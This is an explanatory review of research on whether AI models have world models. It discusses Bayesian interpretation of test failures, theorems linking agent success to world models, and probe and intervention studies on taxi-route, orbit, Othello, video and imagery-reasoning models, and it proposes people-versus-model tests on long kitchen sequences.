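There is a fair objection to treating people and machines alike. We have a great deal of other evidence that people keep track of their surroundings, from finding their keys to crossing a road, so one bad test result barely matters. We have less evidence of this kind for AI models. Bayes' rule shows how much difference it makes:

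odds after the failure = odds before × P(failure if there is a world model) / P(failure if there is none)

As a made-up example, suppose systems with a world model fail a certain long test 60% of the time and systems without one fail it 95% of the time. If we start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of people having a world model, a failure lowers those odds to about 630 to 1. If we start undecided about an AI model, a failure lowers the probability that it has a world model from 50% to about 39%.

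The objection is therefore right that we can draw different conclusions about people and AI models from the same failure. But the conclusions differ because of what we believed beforehand, and the failure itself changes the odds only a little. A failure would be much stronger evidence on a test that systems with a world model rarely fail. If they failed only 10% of the time, a failure would lower the probability that the AI model has a world model to about 10%. Unreadable images and cramped answer formats can make even systems with a world model fail, so it matters to remove such obstacles before drawing a conclusion.

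### The conclusion that survives

The results support the weaker conclusion that the world models of current systems are often less accurate than people's, work over a shorter range, and lose track of some facts too soon.

Accuracy is the share of single changes that a system predicts correctly. Range is how far it can go before errors take over. One way to define it is the number of steps at which half of all sequences are still completely right. If errors are independent, this is

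n = ln(0.5) / ln(q)

where q is the accuracy per step. At 90% the range is about 7 steps, at 99% it is 69, and at 99.9% it is 693. Small differences on a one-step test can therefore hide large differences in range. On ENACT's forward task, GPT-5's range by this measure lies between two and five actions, while people's is longer than nine, the most that ENACT tests.

Persistence is whether a fact stays in the record while the system attends to something else. In the simulated apartment, GPT-6 Astra opened the fridge to put milk away, then started carrying fruit to the table and left the fridge open for almost eight minutes. Cai and colleagues observe that the rest of the home seemed to affect the model's decisions only when something there blocked its next step. They describe only a handful of such episodes, and other results suggest better persistence. On RoboDojo, after studying demonstrations,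 the model did best on the group of tasks meant to test memory, with 70% success at the usual limit compared with 15% to 28% on the other groups.

The model may also have kept track of the open door but failed to close it. Asking it about the door while it was carrying the fruit would help show whether this had happened. If it answered that the door was open, the problem would be how it prioritized its actions, since its record of the door was correct. If it answered that the door was shut, it would still have a world model, but an outdated one.

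## What evidence would show that a model has a world model

Passing or failing a long test doesn't show whether a model has a world model, so researchers look for three other kinds of evidence. The first is generalisation, which means that the model still does well when the questions or surroundings change in ways its training didn't cover. The second is encoding, which means that the model's internal activations contain the state of the scene. The third is use, which means that the model's answers depend on that encoded state and change to match when someone alters it.

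A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. A simple robot vacuum cleaner that turns whenever it bumps into something can clean almost any room, so it generalises across rooms without encoding their layout. A photograph of a kitchen encodes where the cup is but doesn't use that information. A satnav with an old map encodes the streets and uses them to plan every route, but it fails to generalise when the city closes a bridge.

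### Success at goals with many stages

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent can't succeed at a wide enough range of goals without a world model. Their theorem assumes a world with these properties:

- It has a finite number of states and at least two actions.
- The agent sees the whole state.
- The rules never change.
- Some series of actions leads from any state to any other.

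A goal is a series of sub-goals or a choice between several such series. For example, one series could be opening the fridge, taking out the milk and closing the fridge. A goal's depth is its number of sub-goals. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Anyone who can see which action the agent picks for each goal can then estimate P, with an error of at most

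√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it chooses. As a simplified example, suppose a worn latch catches on 70% of pushes. The agent must bet either that the latch will catch at most k times in 100 pushes or that it will catch more than k times. A capable agent chooses the first if k is well above 70 and the second if k is well below it. We can infer the 70% rate from the value of k at which its choice switches, without looking inside the agent.

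The bound tightens sharply as depth increases. For an event with a probability of 50% and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 25 percentage points at depth 10, 7.5 at depth 100 and 2.4 at depth 1,000. Even an agent with a failure rate of 90% at depth 1,000 must have the probability right to within about 7 points. For rare events, the allowed error can exceed the probability itself. At depth 100, an agent with a failure rate of 10% could be off by as much as 1.5 points on an event with a probability of 1%, so it might treat the event as impossible.

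The bound does not apply at depth 1, where the agent has to reach its goal with its next action. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at such goals even when nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. This fits the general weakness of one-step tests, though the proof is about choosing actions, not predicting images.

They also tried the method on trained agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model's average error still shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

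The theorem applies only to agents that succeed, so it is little help in judging a system that fails. As Richens and colleagues point out, an agent could have learned a world model and still fail because it plans badly. When an agent succeeds, the theorem shows that its choices contain the information in a world model, but not that it uses that model to plan.

The result also assumes that the agent can observe everything, which isn't true in a kitchen with closed cupboards. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the world, and to less general agents. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* also covers partial observation, for optimal agents that can start again from the beginning. The model they recover predicts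 what the agent will observe.

Current tests also have too few sub-goals for the bound to be very useful. The navigation test that GPT-6 Astra took has at most four places to find. If each place counts as one sub-goal, even a perfect agent could be wrong by 41 percentage points about an event with a probability of 50%.

### Good predictions without a coherent map

A model can also predict very well on its training task but have a poor world model, which a slight change to the task can reveal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Given a new start and destination, the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a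 given fact from a model's activations, identified the current intersection 91% of the time.

Two further tests gave much worse results. One checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same corner and have the same destination. The other checks whether, when two routes lead to different corners, the model identifies the continuations that are possible from one and not the other. The team also sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one. The last column shows how many routes were still valid when each turn had a 10% chance of such a detour.

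| Training routes | Probe reads the location | Same place treated as the same | Different places told apart | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest under varied traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-route model's directions. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the team added random errors to a set of correct directions at the model's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. Despite its incoherent map, the model produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were detours.

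The same paper explains why checking one step at a time misses such problems, using a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Its failure to track the discs shows up only in a series of moves long enough to fill a column.

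In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit). The team then gave it a little extra training to predict the force on each planet. A system that had learned Newton's laws should learn this easily, because the force follows from the masses and the distance.

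The transformer's answers implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the five formulas didn't include distance. A comparison system given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned rules of thumb that work only for orbits.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of this failure to the design of the transformer. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started out treating neighbouring bins as unrelated, so it never learned an accurate map of space. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on exact coordinates instead, with some noise added to make them robust to their own errors. What these transformers learned depended on how much of the past they could see:

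| Positions the model can see | Force (Newton) | Shape of the ellipse (Kepler) |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | R² about 0.999 | R² about 0.9 |
| Last 100 | R² about 0.9 | R² about 0.998 |

The figures measure how well a probe could read each quantity. The transformer fits an ellipse and continues the curve when it is given a long stretch of the past, but computes something close to the gravitational force when it is given a short one. The ellipse-fitting version predicts better many steps ahead because noise affects it less.

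So failing to find one world model in a system doesn't rule out another. A researcher who looked only for forces would conclude that the long-view transformer represented planetary motion only moderately well, and would miss how well it represents ellipses. A better long-horizon score also doesn't show that a system has learned the deeper law. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the force-based version would work in truly unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this. They also used a simpler set-up than Vafa and colleagues and relied on probes, so their results are more about what the models encode than how well they generalise.

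### Exploring first, then facing a changed test

Most of the evidence on generalisation doesn't include human scores. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose WorldTest, a procedure that both people and models can take. The test-taker first explores an unfamiliar environment for as long as they like, with no goal or reward, and can reset it at any time. They are then given an explicit task in a changed version of that environment. Because the task comes after the exploration, they can't just learn which moves earn points.

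The benchmark built on this procedure, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simulated plant growth and the strategy game Nim. Each has three tasks:

- Watch a sequence with parts covered up and choose what belongs in the covered part of the last frame, from six options.
- Notice when one of the world's rules changes, with partial credit for noticing late.
- Produce a series of actions that leads to a given arrangement.

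Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and tested five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People scored higher in every environment and on every type of task.

That human score is the 80th percentile of 20 people's scores on each problem. The team used it to represent "the average engaged human" because some participants seemed to make little effort. On a problem marked right or wrong, people get a perfect score even if only five of the 20 succeed. Each model had a single attempt. The models also read the grid as a table of colour names, while people saw it on a screen in real time. The results show that some people can learn these worlds well, but they exaggerate a typical person's lead over the models.

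The differences in how people and models explored are more informative. Resetting the world made up about an eighth of the different actions that people tried, and so did waiting to see what would happen. For every model, the two together made up less than 7%. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, which is a good way to test a hypothesis. The models often stuck to a rule they had inferred even after seeing evidence against it. A model can therefore do badly here because it collects poor evidence, even if it could have represented the rules.

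These results are also old for this field. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which also requires players to discover rules by acting, suggests that current models would do much better on AutumnBench.

### Reading the scene from a model's activations

The best-known early evidence of encoding comes from the board game Othello. In work published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, without showing it the board. A probe could still recover the positions of the discs from the transformer's activations.

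Researchers can go further by editing the activations so that the probe reads a black disc as white. If the model then predicts moves that suit the altered board, it must be using something like that board. Richens and colleagues describe this as the usual way to show that an encoded state plays a causal role.

Othello also shows how much a probe can miss. Vafa and colleagues retested two of the original models, one trained on championship games and the other on artificial ones. The two had done similarly well on legal moves and on the probe. But when the team forced them to play unexpected moves, the artificial-games model continued almost perfectly, while the championship model failed immediately.

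When Vafa and colleagues later trained other Othello models to write out the whole board, the boards were often wrong but still implied the right set of legal moves. The models seemed to retain as much of the position as their task required. Probe results also depend on whether the researcher labels the discs as black and white or as belonging to the current player and the opponent.

Video generators now provide similar evidence. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied three video diffusion models, which generate a video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The team ran this process backwards, from a real clip to noise, and recorded the models' activations. They then tested whether a linear probe, which can only compute a fixed weighted sum of the activations, could distinguish physically possible clips from impossible ones.

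The probe was right 81.3% of the time with WAN-1.3B, the best of the three generators, and 71.4% of the time with V-JEPA 2, a model trained to predict missing parts of videos in compressed form. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For simple clips of a thrown ball, probes could also read the ball's starting position almost perfectly from all three generators, and its starting speed nearly as well (R² of 0.88 or more).

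The lead over V-JEPA 2 is weaker evidence than it seems, because results depend heavily on the kind of probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that on one benchmark of paired clips, models in the V-JEPA family score 43% to 48% with linear probes and above 93% with probes that can relate different moments of the video. A more powerful probe finds more of the information in a model, but it may also compute part of the answer itself, in which case part of the world model is in the probe.

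One of Esmati and colleagues' results illustrates the problem. Before WAN processes a clip, another network compresses it, and a linear probe on the compressed clip did no better than chance. The team concludes that the physical signal emerges inside the generator. But the generator gets all its information about a particular clip from the compressed version, so the signal must already be there in a form that a linear probe can't read. The probe's accuracy measures how easily a linear probe can read the information, so a score at chance doesn't show that the information is absent.

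A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, because the probe is trained separately and can learn to pick out a fact that the model's later layers never learned to use. Esmati and colleagues tested whether the model uses such information by adding noise to one layer at a time during generation, then using their probes to estimate how plausible the resulting video was. In WAN, plausibility was easiest to read at layer 22 of 30, but noise did the most harm around layers 3 to 5. Damage to an early layer spreads through all the later ones, so this doesn't prove that the information at layer 22 goes unused. It does mean that the layer where a fact is easiest to read is a poor guide to where the output depends on it.

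### Whether a model uses the scenes it imagines

Some VLMs now generate an internal "mental image" between two passages of written reasoning. Researchers can directly test whether a model uses these images by removing or replacing them and seeing whether the answer changes.

Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a model, WM-VLM, by adding a small image-predicting component to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model first learned to predict how a shape would look after a rotation, and then to answer questions using its own predictions. Each question shows a shape before and after a rotation, and the model must choose which of four pictures shows a new shape after the same rotation.

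WM-VLM got 87.5% right on flat shapes similar to those in its training, compared with 48.3% for the same base model trained to reason in text alone. On unfamiliar flat shapes, the scores were 75.0% and 46.2%. The gains on three-dimensional shapes were 16 to 22 points. Removing or corrupting the predicted images sharply reduced accuracy, so the model was using them.

WM-VLM didn't always need its predicted images to be precise. On the familiar flat shapes, it answered 89% of questions correctly when its predicted image matched the true one better than any alternative, and 36% otherwise. On unfamiliar three-dimensional shapes, only 13% of the predicted images passed this check, yet the model still answered 72% of the questions correctly. A vague image may be enough to rule out wrong options, or the model may have another way of finding the answer.

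WM-VLM shows that a VLM can learn to use a built-in predictor after being shown the correct intermediate images for one narrow skill, but not that an ordinary VLM has such a predictor.

Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, tested four other models that reason with internal images, using 100 questions for each. They deleted the images, shuffled them or swapped in images from another question, then measured the probability the model still assigned to its original answer. These changes had little effect in most cases, while the same changes to the written reasoning lowered the probability more. But for one of the four models, Mirage, swapping in written reasoning from another question had about as little effect as swapping in images.

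Luo and colleagues blame the way these models learn. Training first makes the internal images resemble useful pictures, and then rewards only the right text. A model that ignores its images can earn the same reward. In the notation of information theory, the result is

I(answer; mental image | question, picture, text) ≈ 0

Someone who already has the question, the original picture and the written reasoning learns almost nothing more about the answer from the model's mental images. Producing these images can still help a little by giving the model extra computation, whatever they show.

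The team's remedy, AnchorSim, trains the model to make different predictions with and without access to its mental images. This raised the average score on nine benchmarks by 13.5 points over the base model, and disturbing the images now affected the answers. The training rewards that sensitivity, which partly explains why it appeared, so the higher scores are better evidence that the images became useful.

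Generating images while reasoning helps a model with some tasks but not others. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, tested the image-generating model BAGEL on seven kinds of task. Generating images helped significantly where the scene is hard to describe in words. It gave no clear advantage in mazes or in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where a few coordinates describe the whole state. Wu and colleagues also found signs that the model tracked its position in the maze internally, without writing or drawing it. A model that gains nothing from drawing may therefore still have a world model in another form.

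BAGEL was tested on ENACT without generating any images. Having it generate an image of the scene after each action would show whether the images slow the drop in its accuracy as sequences get longer.

### What a model says about the scene

Written predictions are easier to check than activations, and outside researchers can collect them from proprietary models. Bourigault found that many correct answers come with physically inconsistent accounts of the scene. Bourigault also tried to separate errors in reading the scene from errors in predicting the change. Giving GPT-4o the correct starting state raised its accuracy by only 2 points, and giving it the correct change as well added another 19. The gains for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were 16 and 30 points, so both models had more trouble predicting the change than reading the scene.

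Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate of the seven models, lost 9 points of accuracy when given the correct starting state and another 13 when given the correct change. Bourigault suggests that the supplied facts disrupted the model's way of checking its work. Supplying the true state may therefore change how a model reasons, as well as the information it has.

An inconsistent account is only weak evidence against a coherent world model, because a model may work out the answer in one way and explain it in another. Altering the account is a better test of whether the model uses it. Wang, Gao and colleagues planted a false fact in a model's description of a text environment, and the model's later predictions reflected it. In that setting, the model clearly used the written description as its record of the scene.

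### Adding a human comparison on long sequences

Nobody can edit a person's mental record of a kitchen, so a direct comparison between people and models has to use behaviour. Three of the methods above would work for both. Researchers could show two different series of events that leave a kitchen in the same state and ask what can happen next. They could interrupt a long series and ask what state the kitchen is in at that point, as Bourigault does for single changes. They could also lengthen AutumnBench's planning tasks and report what a typical person scores. Probes and edits could then show what happens inside open-weight models on the same questions.

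ENACT's scene graphs would supply the correct labels for a probe, but its images nearly always show the objects that matter. A probe could detect the state of the fridge door from the latest image, even if the model remembered nothing. A better test would hide a cup in a cupboard and vary the number of events before someone opens the door. Researchers should also run the probe on an untrained copy of the model, to measure how well the probe does without anything the model learned in training. In the taxi study, a probe on an untrained transformer identified the intersection only 10% of the time.

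Suppose people answer correctly at every sequence length, while a model does well after two events but badly after 20. To interpret that gap, we need to know whether a probe can still decode the cup's location after 20 events, and whether editing the encoded location changes the model's answer.

| Probe finds the cup after 20 events | Editing its location changes the answer to match | Most likely meaning |
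|---|---|---|
| No, but it did after two | Yes, after two | The model has a record of the scene, but the record doesn't last as long as a person's |
| Yes | No | The model encodes the location but doesn't use it |
| Yes | Yes | The model keeps and uses the record, so something else causes its errors, such as the answer format |
| No, and it never did | Not testable | The model may have no record of the cup, or may store it in a form that the probe can't read |

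If the model matches people at every length instead, the next step is to change the situation, for example by having someone move the cup to another cupboard halfway through. A model that relied on a shortcut, as the taxi models did, would probably start to fail, while people would do as well as before. If people also gave inconsistent answers about two kitchens in the same state, the test would require more coherence than human world models have, and a model's failure couldn't count as a gap.
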